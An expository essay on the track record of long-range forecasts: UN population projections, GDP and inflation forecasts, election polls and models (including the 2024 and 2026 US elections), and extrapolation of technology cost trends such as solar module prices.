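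The UN's prediction intervals have a better record for total population, although the test was short. Raftery and colleagues fitted the model to data for 1950 to 1990 and projected the populations of 159 countries to 2010. The projections were reasonably accurate and the intervals reasonably well calibrated. But most of the adults of 2010 were already alive in 1990, so we can learn little from a 20-year test about whether fertility eventually returns to 2.1. The method also left out uncertainty about migration, and Raftery and colleagues acknowledged that fertility errors in different countries might be more closely linked than it allowed. If so, intervals for groups of countries would be too narrow, because fewer of the errors would cancel.

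### When world population will peak

In 2019 the UN projected that the world's population would be 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing. Its 2022 revision projected a peak of 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. The 2024 revision projects a peak of 10.3 billion, also in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow fall to 10.2 billion in 2100, which is 700 million fewer than the UN projected a decade earlier. The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years before.

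It attributes the change to rapid falls in fertility in populous countries. Li Junhua, the UN's under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, also said in a statement in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) that birth rates in some countries were even lower than expected.

The jump from 30% to 80% would be unsurprising even if the earlier probability was well calibrated. A well-calibrated 30% chance can rise to 80% in up to three cases out of eight (0.3 ÷ 0.8). If it did so more often, the event would happen more than 30% of the time. The UN forecasters' frequent overestimates of fertility since the 1970s are stronger evidence against their method.

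Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think the UN's population forecast is still too high. They expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They argue, in part, that the UN's recent figures are already out of date, because 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

They also think world fertility has already fallen below replacement, which the UN's central projection puts two decades away. This depends partly on how the replacement level is calculated. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* explains that women worldwide need to have about 2.08 children on average to have one girl, because more boys are born than girls. Only 94% of girls live to childbearing age, so the replacement level is 2.08 ÷ 0.94, or 2.21. The UN estimates current world fertility at 2.3, while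 The Spectator estimates it at 2.18 after adjusting for low birth counts in many countries. An error of a few per cent in the number of births is enough to change whether world fertility is above or below replacement.

Over the longer term, forecasters disagree about whether low fertility will recover. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separated fertility in 236 countries since 1950 into a worldwide trend and national trends. They found that 219 of the national trends are downward and none is levelling off. They know of no economic force that would push fertility back to 2.1 births per woman, and expect long-run rates of about 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe.

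The recoveries in Europe may be weaker evidence against them than they seem. The annual rate drops when women postpone having children and rises again when they stop postponing, even if they end up with no more children than before. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) avoids this problem by counting the children each generation of women has over a lifetime. Where that number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. This is good evidence against assuming a return to 2.1, though it can't show what generations not yet born will do. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's own answer to whether fertility will recover is "We do not know".

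Momentum doesn't rule out their earlier peak. In the UN's projection, it adds 1.4 billion people by 2054, taking the world from 8.2 to 9.6 billion. Fertility well below replacement can offset part of that growth. The UN expects the population to reach 10 billion in 2061 (Buchholz, 2026, *Global population growth is slowing*). If the population instead peaks at 9 billion in 2056, the 2024 projection will be about 10% too high after three decades, twice the largest miss that Our World in Data found.

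The UN normally updates its population projections every two years (Wilmoth, 2024, *Overview of the World Population Prospects 2024*). But in November 2026 the UN Population Division's website still listed no edition newer than the 2024 one, so the UN's forecasts do not yet include the latest shortfall in births.

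## Economic growth and inflation: short memory, steadier averages

Population forecasts can start from people already born, who will make up most of the population in 20 years, but almost none of next year's economic output exists yet. Economic forecasters have to rely on current conditions persisting, and growth in GDP (total output) persists only weakly. Average growth over ten years or more is steadier, but a small error in the average rate compounds into a large error in income.

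### When a forecast stops being informative

Always forecasting the average of a series gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the series. Breitung and Knüppel therefore call a forecast uninformative once its error variance is as large as the variance of the series. Suppose that quarterly growth averages 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so its variance is 0.36. Forecasts with a mean squared error of 0.27 have a skill of 25%, because their error is 25% below the variance. If the error rises to 0.36, they are no more useful than forecasting the average.

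A small sample can make a useless forecast look good by luck, so Breitung and Knüppel used two tests. An error test checks whether the forecast errors are reliably smaller than the variance. A correlation test checks whether outcomes tend to be higher when forecasts are higher. Forecasts that are always a point too high could fail the error test but pass the correlation test, because they rise and fall with the outcomes.

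They applied both tests to the Consensus Economics panel's average forecasts for eight economies, mostly between 1996 and 2016. The table shows how many quarters beyond the current one the forecasts remained informative.

| | US | Euro area | Japan | Germany | UK | Italy | Canada | France | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, error test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
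| GDP, correlation test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Consumer prices, error test | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Consumer prices, correlation test | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The forecasters seem to have known how limited their foresight was. Their longer-range forecasts of US inflation in 2016 settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the whole period.

These figures may be slightly too low, because the tests can miss weak forecasting ability. In simulations with 100 quarters of data, where forecasts were informative two quarters ahead, the tests found the right limit in only 21% to 36% of cases and most often put it at one quarter. Forecasts can also be informative further ahead when a government announces its plans. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods affected by large changes in value-added tax in Japan and the UK. When they included those periods,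 Japanese inflation forecasts were informative for at least six quarters, because forecasters knew about the tax changes well in advance.

### Quarterly and year-on-year growth

The three-quarter limit for consumer prices is due in large part to the use of year-on-year rates, which include quarters the forecaster already knows. Suppose a forecaster can't predict quarterly rates at all, and these rates are independent with a variance of 1 each, so the year-on-year rate has a variance of 4.

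One of the four quarters in the year ending two quarters from now is already over. The forecaster uses the average for the other three, so the error variance is 3 and the skill is 25%. The skill is 50% for the year ending next quarter and 75% for the year ending this quarter. It is zero for the year ending three quarters from now, because all four quarters are unknown.

The Consensus panel gives its forecasts in the last month of a quarter, when it already has some of that quarter's price data. This adds one quarter of apparent skill, bringing the total to three. On this reasoning, Bundesbank researchers concluded that forecasts of quarterly inflation may be informative only for the current quarter.

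The definition matters just as much for GDP. Breitung and Knüppel cite a 2007 study by Galbraith and Tkacz that found forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of year-on-year growth were informative for about four quarters. For a business that wants to know whether sales will pick up next spring, the quarterly result is the relevant one.

### The record on recessions

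An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared Consensus forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession. By that definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12%, were recessions.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
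|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes its *World Economic Outlook* twice a year, made almost identical forecasts. Its April forecasts for the following year included six of the 153 recessions.

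For 134 of the 153 recessions, forecasters had cut their growth forecasts by October of the year before, but by much too little. In January 2008, the consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3%, and it fell in steps to about −3%.

Forecasters miss nearly every recession a year ahead, and much of this failure follows from the short memory of growth. Suppose a country grows by 3% on average and carries 0.24 of each year's deviation from that average into the next, which is typical for rich countries. The forecast of next year's growth with the smallest expected error would be negative only if output were currently falling by more than 9.5% a year. A sensible single-number forecast will therefore almost never show a recession a year ahead, even when the chance of one is well above 12%. A published probability of recession would be more useful, and easier to judge, than the sign of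 the growth forecast.

Forecasters also seem to take in news too slowly. If they used new information fully, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. But An and colleagues found that when the panel cut a forecast by one point between October and April, it cut it by a further 0.35 points on average by the following October. The pattern was not statistically detectable in recession years alone, though, so slowness is unlikely to be the main reason forecasters miss recessions.

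Incentives may also explain the missed recessions, since a forecaster may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by predicting one correctly. However, forecasters also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters lacked information or lacked models that produce large swings.

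### More recent forecasts

Newer evaluations also show that forecasts are useful only a short way ahead, and that a bad period can greatly change the size of errors. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points, for rates measured over the previous four quarters.

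| | Inflation, 2015–19 | Inflation, 2022–25 | GDP growth, 2015–19 | GDP growth, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 year ahead | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 years ahead | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 years ahead | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Errors in inflation forecasts stopped growing beyond a horizon of a year or two in both periods, as expected for a quantity that returns to its average. But one-year errors were six times as large in the later period as in the earlier one. A range for 2022 based on the errors of 2015–19 would have been far too narrow.

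Inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank attributes about half of that miss to the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. Over the whole decade, its inflation forecasts for the first year ahead were better than those of a simple model that uses only past inflation, but its forecasts for two and three years ahead were no better. The same was true of its growth forecasts.

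The IMF's growth forecasts for two to five years ahead have also tended to be too high, though its short-term forecasts showed little bias, according to *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021). *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts* (Sholomytskyi, 2026) found the same optimism for 29 economies between 1999 and 2023. The IMF's forecasts also took too little account of how growth in other economies tends to rise and fall with growth in the United States and China.

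### Averages over decades

Averaging over even a few years makes growth a little easier to forecast. CBO (2015) found that its forecasts of annual output growth since the early 1980s had a typical error of 1.4 percentage points over two-year periods and 1.2 points over five-year periods.

Lunsford and West's hindcasts go much further. They tested six methods on 136 series of about 150 years each, which cover ten variables in up to 18 countries. The three simple methods are independent draws around an average, the fading-memory model, and a random walk. The other three use only the slow swings in the data. One of these, the flexible slow-swing model, averages over eight degrees of persistence so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

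The table shows how often their 68% intervals contained the outcome in the typical case. Growth, inflation and similar variables tend to return to their averages, while interest rates, exchange rates and the investment share of GDP can stay away from theirs for decades.

| Method | Variables | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Growth, inflation and similar | 50% | 42% | 27% |
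| Fading memory | Growth, inflation and similar | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Flexible slow-swing model | Growth, inflation and similar | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| Fading memory | Interest rates and similar | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Random walk | Interest rates and similar | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Over horizons of 10 and 25 years, Lunsford and West judged the fading-memory and flexible models reasonably well calibrated for growth and similar variables. They judged the random walk reasonably well calibrated for interest rates and similar variables. No method worked for both groups, so a forecaster must first decide whether a variable returns to its average.

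None of the methods was reliable at 50 years. The random walk's figure was 78%, but it varied greatly from one series to another, with the middle half ranging from 44% to 89%. This matters because the US Social Security Administration publishes 75-year economic projections.

Good calibration also has a price. At ten years, the fading-memory intervals were typically about 40% wider than those from independent draws. Lunsford and West weighed width against accuracy with the Winkler score, which for a 68% interval is

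score = width of the interval + 6.25 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Lower scores are better. The two methods scored almost the same for growth and similar variables, although one had the right coverage and the other was badly overconfident. The wider intervals missed less often, but their extra width raised their score by about as much as the fewer misses lowered it.

### From growth rates to incomes

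A well-calibrated interval can still be too wide to act on. CBO (2026) estimated a two-thirds chance that US output would grow by between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026. Growth of 0.5% is close to a stall, while 3.9% is about twice the 1.8% a year that CBO expects from 2027 to 2036. A government would want to stimulate the economy in the first case but not in the second.

Average growth rates vary less over longer periods, but the differences have a larger effect on incomes. If planners in a country with an average income of $50,000 forecast growth of 2% a year for 25 years, they would expect that income to reach 50,000 × 1.02^25, or about $82,000.

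| Actual growth per year | Income after 25 years | Error of the 2% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | $64,100 | 28% too high |
| 1.5% | $72,500 | 13% too high |
| 2.0% | $82,000 | none |
| 2.5% | $92,700 | 12% too low |

An error of half a percentage point in annual growth would go unnoticed in a one-year forecast, but over 25 years it compounds to an error of about an eighth in the level of income. Even with a perfectly calibrated interval of 1.0% to 2.5% for average growth, planners would not know whether people will be 28% richer by then, 85% richer, or somewhere in between. A pension scheme that is affordable at the top of that range may not be at the bottom.

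### Why fast growth rarely lasts

A country's growth does not necessarily return to its own recent average. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in GDP per person across decades in up to 142 countries. The correlation between one decade and the next was between 0.24 and 0.36, so a decade's growth explained only 6% to 13% of the differences between countries in the following one. The correlation between growth in the 1970s and growth in the 2000s was about zero.

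As a rule of thumb, a country that grows 5 points faster than average in one decade will grow only 1 to 2 points faster in the next. IMF forecasters allowed for some slowing, but not enough. In their forecasts for 2014 to 2018, countries kept about 48% of their past difference from average growth, compared with 26% in the historical data for similar periods.

Pritchett and Summers applied the historical pattern to China, whose GDP was $8.9 trillion in 2013. If income per person kept growing at 9.7% a year, GDP would reach $60 trillion in 2033, or $36 trillion if growth slowed to 7%. Their regression predicted growth of 5.0% a year in the first decade and 3.3% in the second, which would bring GDP to $21 trillion.

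Pritchett and Summers found that larger countries had, if anything, less persistent growth, so China's size gives little reason to expect it to be an exception. Booms did last longer than slumps, with a carry-over of 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for those growing more slowly. But even at 0.44, more than half of the advantage disappears within a decade.

Extrapolating a country's own growth rate can work well when that rate is already close to the long-run average for all countries, about 2% a year, as in their example of Denmark. Someone in 1916 who knew Denmark's income per person in 1910 and its growth rate of 1.9% a year could have projected income in 2010 at $23,212, in constant 1990 dollars. The actual figure was $23,513. Assuming a return to the world average would have given a similar answer. With a growth rate of 1.4%, the same calculation would have given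 about $14,500.

Denmark is also a country that stayed rich. In 1890 Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany, and much richer than Norway or Sweden. A forecaster at the time could not have known which of these countries would keep growing steadily. Lunsford and West's data also come almost entirely from countries that are rich today, so their intervals may be too narrow for a country whose future is less certain.

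### Do stable averages hide structural breaks?

All these methods could fail after a structural break, especially one that shifts the average itself.

If a break shifted the average, the original version of Breitung and Knüppel's error test set too high a standard for short forecasts, because it compared them with the average over the whole period, which nobody knew at the time. Their 2021 paper added tests against the average that people could have calculated at each date, and the results were much the same.

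The best argument for forecasting decades ahead with methods that ignore breaks is that the historical record already contains large ones. Lunsford and West's series run through two world wars, the Depression and several monetary systems, and these methods still gave reasonable prediction intervals at 10 and 25 years. This is a fair argument for using them as a default, but it is weaker than the total of 136 series suggests, because each country supplies only a few separate 25-year periods, and the wars and the Depression hit many countries at once.

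Sudden breaks in trend are harder to dismiss in poorer countries. Pritchett and Summers found that growth there often changes abruptly, and that fast growth is more likely to end in a large, sudden drop than in a gradual slowdown. They argued that China's extensive state control and authoritarian government made such a drop more likely, though not inevitable, and that planners should consider a much wider range of outcomes. In richer countries, the Bank of England suspects that firms and workers have changed how they set prices and wages since the pandemic, because inflation stayed high for longer than its models implied. A few years of data are not enough to tell whether this is a lasting change or the slow fading of one very large shock.

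The records are least informative about a lasting jump to much faster growth, which some people expect from AI. Most of them begin in the 1870s, when several of these countries had already industrialised, so they contain few examples of such a jump.

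## Elections: when the result comes into view

Unlike economic growth, an election produces one result on a known date, so researchers can compare how well polls predicted the results of past elections a given number of days before the vote. Polls become more accurate as the vote approaches, but forecasters often know the vote share fairly well while the winner is still in doubt.

### The timeline method

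The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Robert Erikson introduced the timeline method in 2002. For a given day, say 100 days before the vote, the researcher takes the polls from that day in many past elections and fits the straight line that best relates them to the results:

vote share = a + b × poll share + error

The researcher then does the same for 99 days, 98 days and so on. Each party in each country has its own constant a, and b is the fraction of a poll lead that lasts until the vote. If a is 25 and b is 0.5, a candidate polling at 60% can expect 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55%, so a 20-point lead over a single rival shrinks to 10. The typical size of the remaining error measures how predictable the vote was that many days ahead.

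In *Election Forecasting*, Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien applied the method to more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries between 1942 and 2014. They measured the average error of the raw polls and the typical error of the fitted line, both in percentage points of vote share.

| | Presidential elections | Legislative elections | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw polls: average miss on the last day | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
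| Raw polls: days out when within half a point of that | 18 | 39 | 27 |
| Fitted line: typical error on the last day | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Fitted line: days out when within half a point of that | 48 | 139 | 104 |

For US presidential elections alone, the fitted line had a typical error of 3.0 points on the last day, and its error was within half a point of that 86 days before the election. Raw polls reached that level only 14 days before, because they don't account for the tendency of early leads to shrink.

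The 86-day figure is a generous estimate of how early polls come close to their final accuracy. Jennings and colleagues looked for the day from which the lower end of the error's 95% confidence interval stays within half a point of the final error. With only 16 elections the interval is wide, so the best estimate of the error on that day may still be more than half a point higher than the final error. Polls were also missing on about 90% of days, and the researchers filled each gap using the polls before and after it, but a forecaster at the time could not have seen the later poll.

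The historical average makes a suitable reference forecast. Someone who guessed each party's average share in those 16 elections would have had a typical error of about 6 points, so the last polls had a skill of roughly 75%. Polls taken much earlier had far less skill. *The Timeline of Presidential Elections* tracked how much of the variation in the vote the polls explained over the last 300 days of the campaigns from 1952 to 2008, and found that they explained very little at the start of that period.

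### Bounces and bumps

A candidate's support may jump after a party convention or a scandal. Researchers call the jump a bounce if it fades before the vote and a bump if it lasts. After a bounce, support reverts to its mean, while bumps accumulate like the shocks of a random walk.

If every movement in the polls were a temporary bounce, the average of several months of polls would be a better forecast than the latest one, and forecasting early would lose little accuracy. The latest poll would be the best guide if every movement were instead a lasting bump, but an early forecast would then miss all the later bumps.

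Even so, bumps may add less error than one might expect. Suppose the final polls are typically off by 3 points and lasting changes in opinion are typically 1 point a month. The variances add, so the typical error is √(9 + 3), or 3.5 points, three months out and √(9 + 10), or 4.4 points, ten months out. Most of the error at three months would still be there in the final polls.

Wlezien found that conventions matter quite a lot and debates hardly at all, while other events have small effects that add up. In his account, campaigns mainly "deliver" the fundamentals, meaning voters' party loyalties and their judgement of the president's record. If that is right, polls drift towards a result that can be partly predicted from other information.

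### Why votes for parties settle earlier

Voters in legislative elections, especially in parliamentary systems, mostly choose between parties they have known for years. In presidential elections, many voters know little about the candidates until late in the campaign, so their preferences are more likely to change. Jennings and colleagues found support for this explanation within legislative elections. Raw polls came within half a point of their final accuracy 52 days before the election in parliamentary systems, but only 16 days before it in countries with a president as head of government.

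The lower average miss in legislative elections is less informative because many of them include small parties, and polls can't miss by many points on a party that gets 4% of the vote.

Jennings and Wlezien (2016), in *The Timeline of Elections*, found that early polls in most countries contain substantial information about the result and become more informative as the vote nears. Surprises are still possible, as in the British election of 2017, when support for the Labour Party rose by nearly 20 points during the campaign and polls came close to the result only near the end.

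### Models based on the economy and the president's record

Structural models forecast the vote from the fundamentals, typically economic growth, the president's approval rating and how long the president's party has held office. smotus (2026), the blog of the political scientist Seth Masket, gives a simple one for US midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term:

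seats gained by the president's party = −49.9 + 5.3 × income growth + 1.2 × approval − 0.2 × House seats held

With approval at 39%, 218 seats held and income growth of 1%, the formula gives a loss of about 41 seats. Ten more points of approval would reduce that to 29.

Forecasters usually publish such models two to three months before the vote. The median lead was 67 days for the 2004 US presidential election, 99 days for 2012 and 78 days for 2016. By then they can measure approval and most of the relevant economic growth. A year ahead they would have to forecast both, and economists' growth forecasts are barely informative beyond two quarters.

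*Long-Range State-Level 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* (DeSart, 2024) avoids this problem by leaving out the economy. The model predicts each state's vote from its previous result, national polls taken 13 months before the election, the candidates' home states, and how many consecutive terms the president's party has held the White House. The party loses about one point for each of those terms. DeSart's year-ahead forecasts missed the Democratic share of the national vote by 0.8 points in 2016 and 2.3 points in 2020.

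Most of the accuracy of a state forecast comes from the previous result. State results in 2016 and 2020 had a correlation of 0.99. DeSart's model gives the right winner in 90% of states for 2016 and 96% for 2020, though it was fitted partly to those elections. Assuming that every state would vote for the same party as last time would have given the right winner in 88% of states in 2016 and 90% in 2020.

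### How the 2024 models did

In November 2023, DeSart's model gave the Republican candidate a 74% chance of winning the presidency. It predicted 312 votes for the Republican and 226 for the Democrat in the Electoral College, which chooses the president. Those were the exact totals a year later, even though the Democrats had replaced their candidate.

Mongrain and Stegmaier report in *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts* that a political-economy model of the states and an average of five state-level forecasts also predicted an Electoral College result of 226 to 312. Polls underestimated Donald Trump's support, and models that relied heavily on them did less well.

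The exact match is less impressive than it sounds because Trump won all the closest states. Any model that leaned slightly Republican in each of them would have predicted his 312 electoral votes. DeSart's model also gave the Democrats an 86% chance of winning the national popular vote, which they lost by about 1.5 points.

### Forecasting a share and forecasting a winner

A forecast can be accurate about the vote and still leave the winner uncertain. Suppose a candidate is forecast to lead by one point, and forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard error of three points, so about two-thirds of outcomes fall within three points of the forecast. The rival wins if the forecast overstates the lead by more than one point, or a third of a standard error. That happens 37% of the time, so the leader has a 63% chance of winning.

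If the three-point error applies to the candidate's share of the vote, the result is harder to predict. In a two-way race, every point one candidate loses goes to the other, so the error in the lead is six points. The table shows the leader's chance of winning.

| Standard error of the lead | 1-point lead | 3-point lead | 6-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 75% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 3 points | 63% | 84% | 98% |
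| 6 points | 57% | 69% | 84% |

When a candidate leads by one point, halving the error from three points to 1.5 raises the leader's chance of winning only from 63% to 75%. When the lead is large, even a poor estimate of the vote is enough to identify the winner.

Electoral rules can also let a candidate or party win the most votes and still lose. In 61% of DeSart's 2024 simulations, the Democrat won more votes but lost the presidency. Before the 2026 midterms, *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) reported estimates that the Democrats needed a lead of about four points to win half the seats in the House of Representatives, because of where district boundaries lay. One team expected them to win 54% of the two-party vote, a lead of eight points. That is four points more than they needed, which gives them a 91% chance of winning the House if the standard error is three points.

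### The 2026 midterms

The Democrats won the House easily in November 2026. Curran (2026), in *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*, put them at 258 seats, a gain of 44, with four races still uncalled. Forecasters had foreseen the direction of the result more than a year in advance, but most underestimated its size.

The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms since the Second World War, and the average change was a loss of 25 seats, according to the CPS Blog of the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. The table compares this pattern with published forecasts.

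| Forecast | Date | Republican loss of House seats |
|---|---|---|
| Average of post-war midterms | Available years ahead | 25 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien's model | October 2025 | 28 |
| The same model with newer data | February 2026 | 49 |
| FiftyPlusOne | August 2026 | 16 |
| Whiteley | Published autumn 2026 | 23 |
| Tien and Lewis-Beck's final range | Published autumn 2026 | 17 to 33 |
| Result | November 2026 | 44 |

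The year-ahead forecast was only three seats more accurate than the historical average. The forecast rose by 21 seats in four months as Trump's approval rating fell, which shows how much a structural model depends on inputs that nobody knows a year ahead. The February version came closest, but one election isn't enough evidence that February is a better time to forecast than October.

Later forecasts were too cautious. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026), in *Political Economy Forecasts*, added local conditions and candidate quality to their model. They did better on the Senate, where they expected Republicans to lose six or seven seats and Democrats gained seats in seven states. Whiteley (2026), in *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data*, used results going back to the Civil War and predicted that Democrats would win only 47 Senate seats, short of a majority. FiftyPlusOne's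 *Election forecast*, published 92 days before the vote, put Democrats at 230 House seats, at least 28 too few.

*Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) reports that all 12 House predictions in a journal's special issue favoured the Democrats. This is weak evidence of skill, because the Republicans had a majority of only three seats, and the president's party had lost at least four in each of the 18 post-war midterms in which it lost seats. Based on the historical record alone, the Democrats had about a 90% chance of winning the House. The Senate was a harder test, and most of the special issue's forecasters expected the Republicans to win it narrowly.

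The final polls were also off. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, compares a Democratic lead of about 9 points in the last three weeks of polling with an actual margin of about 14, and attributes most of the gap to pollsters' models of who would vote. A five-point error in the lead is about 2.5 points in each party's share, not far above the 2.1-point average error of last-day polls in legislative elections in presidential systems. Rothschild (2026), however, called it a major miss in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*.

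This error did not matter for the House, where the Democrats were far ahead, but it did in close contests. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, found that the final polling averages showed the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

### More than one election ahead

Across the 44 countries, polls taken nearly three years before a vote correlate somewhat with the result, probably in large part because big parties tend to stay big. They are much less useful for predicting which of two evenly matched parties will win.

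A few regularities help predict elections from further ahead. States that lean strongly towards one party usually still do at the next election, and a party that has held the White House for several terms tends to lose a little support. That penalty is only about a point per term in DeSart's model, smaller than the typical error of the polls on the day before a presidential election.

The most reliable pattern is that the president's party loses House seats in midterms. Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections* counts such losses in 20 of the 22 midterms from 1938 to 2022. In 2022, a forecaster could have said that whichever party won the presidency in 2024 would probably lose House seats in 2026, but could not have said with any confidence which party that would be.

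## Technology costs and performance: extending a trend

Technology forecasters rarely have a fixed date to predict for, as election forecasters do, but they often have a trend that has run for decades. Farmer and Lafond report that solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, adjusted for inflation. The price of coal, by contrast, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend.

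Extending a cost trend has worked fairly well up to 20 years ahead. Forecasts of when a particular new capability will arrive have a much weaker record.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage r each year:

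cost after t years = cost today × (1 − r)^t

If a battery costs $100 today and gets 10% cheaper every year, it will cost about $35 after ten years (100 × 0.9^10) and $12 after twenty.

Wright's law comes from a 1936 paper on the cost of airplanes by Theodore Wright. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright put the savings in labour down to workers' growing experience and better tools, and considered only one fixed design. Forecasters now apply the law to improvements of every kind. It holds that cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles:

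cost = cost today × (cumulative production ÷ cumulative production today)^(−b)

With b = 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80. A battery that costs $100 when firms have made a million of them will cost $80 at two million, $64 at four million and $51 at eight million.

Wright's law and Moore's law agree as long as cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If it doubles every two years, a 20% cost reduction per doubling is the same as a reduction of about 10.6% a year. Once the market fills up and doubling takes ten years, the cost falls by only about 2% a year under Wright's law, but still by 10.6% under Moore's. A forecast from Wright's law therefore depends on how much firms produce.

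Past data barely separate Wright's law from Moore's law. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found a similarly small advantage. It also found that the two laws' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size, so a forecaster who gets the same answer from both learns little more than from one. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined the two laws, but it did far worse than either alone. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the difficulty of estimating an extra parameter from short, noisy records.

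A government that hopes to make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them needs to know whether higher production lowers costs or whether costs would fall over time anyway. Costs usually fall as production rises, but lower prices may be causing the higher sales. The Second World War helps separate these effects, because the US government ordered tanks to win the war, whatever they cost, and cut production sharply afterwards. In a study of that period that Way and colleagues describe, about half of the fall in costs came from producing more of each item and half from a general trend over time.

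### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar modules, 39% for transistors and 57% for DNA sequencing. Some of the records are crude, since a television set, for example, isn't the same product twenty years later.

They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, so a random shock changes the cost by a percentage, not a fixed amount. For every possible starting year, they averaged the previous five yearly changes and extended that average up to 20 years ahead. Five changes is very little data, but using so few allowed them to make 6,391 forecasts.

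The errors grew with lead time at the rate the random-walk formula implies, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond's extended formula, in which a fraction θ (theta) of each shock recurs the following year, is

error variance = K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ]

As before, h is the number of years ahead, m the number of past yearly changes and K the typical size of a year's shock. With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at almost every lead time from one to 20 years. That value was chosen because it fitted, and the average estimated from the individual records was only about 0.25. Still, a single value had to fit 20 lead times, and it could easily have failed to.

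Forecast errors shrank as the researchers used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as expected if each technology's rate of improvement is constant. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, which made forecast errors larger. The typical shock was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms.

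### Solar modules 10 and 20 years ahead

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of 0.10 in the logarithm of the price and a typical shock of 0.15. Starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, their formula gives the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars:

| | 10 years ahead (2023) | 20 years ahead (2033) |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $0.30 | $0.11 |
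| Two-thirds range | $0.15 to $0.62 | $0.03 to $0.35 |
| 95% range | $0.07 to $1.29 | $0.01 to $1.12 |
| Chance of a higher price than in 2013 | 8% | 4% |

The top of the two-thirds range is about four times the bottom after ten years and ten times after twenty, but the chance that modules will cost more than in 2013 halves between those dates. If the estimated trend is the true one, the forecast's skill against "no change" is about 62% at ten years and 72% at twenty. Whether the forecast is useful depends on the decision. A government choosing which industry to support may need to know only that modules will very probably get cheaper, while a manufacturer borrowing money for a factory needs a much narrower range of prices.

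With only five past changes instead of the long record, the typical error in the logarithm of the price 20 years ahead would be about 1.7 times as large.

### Forecasts from 2020 checked against 2025

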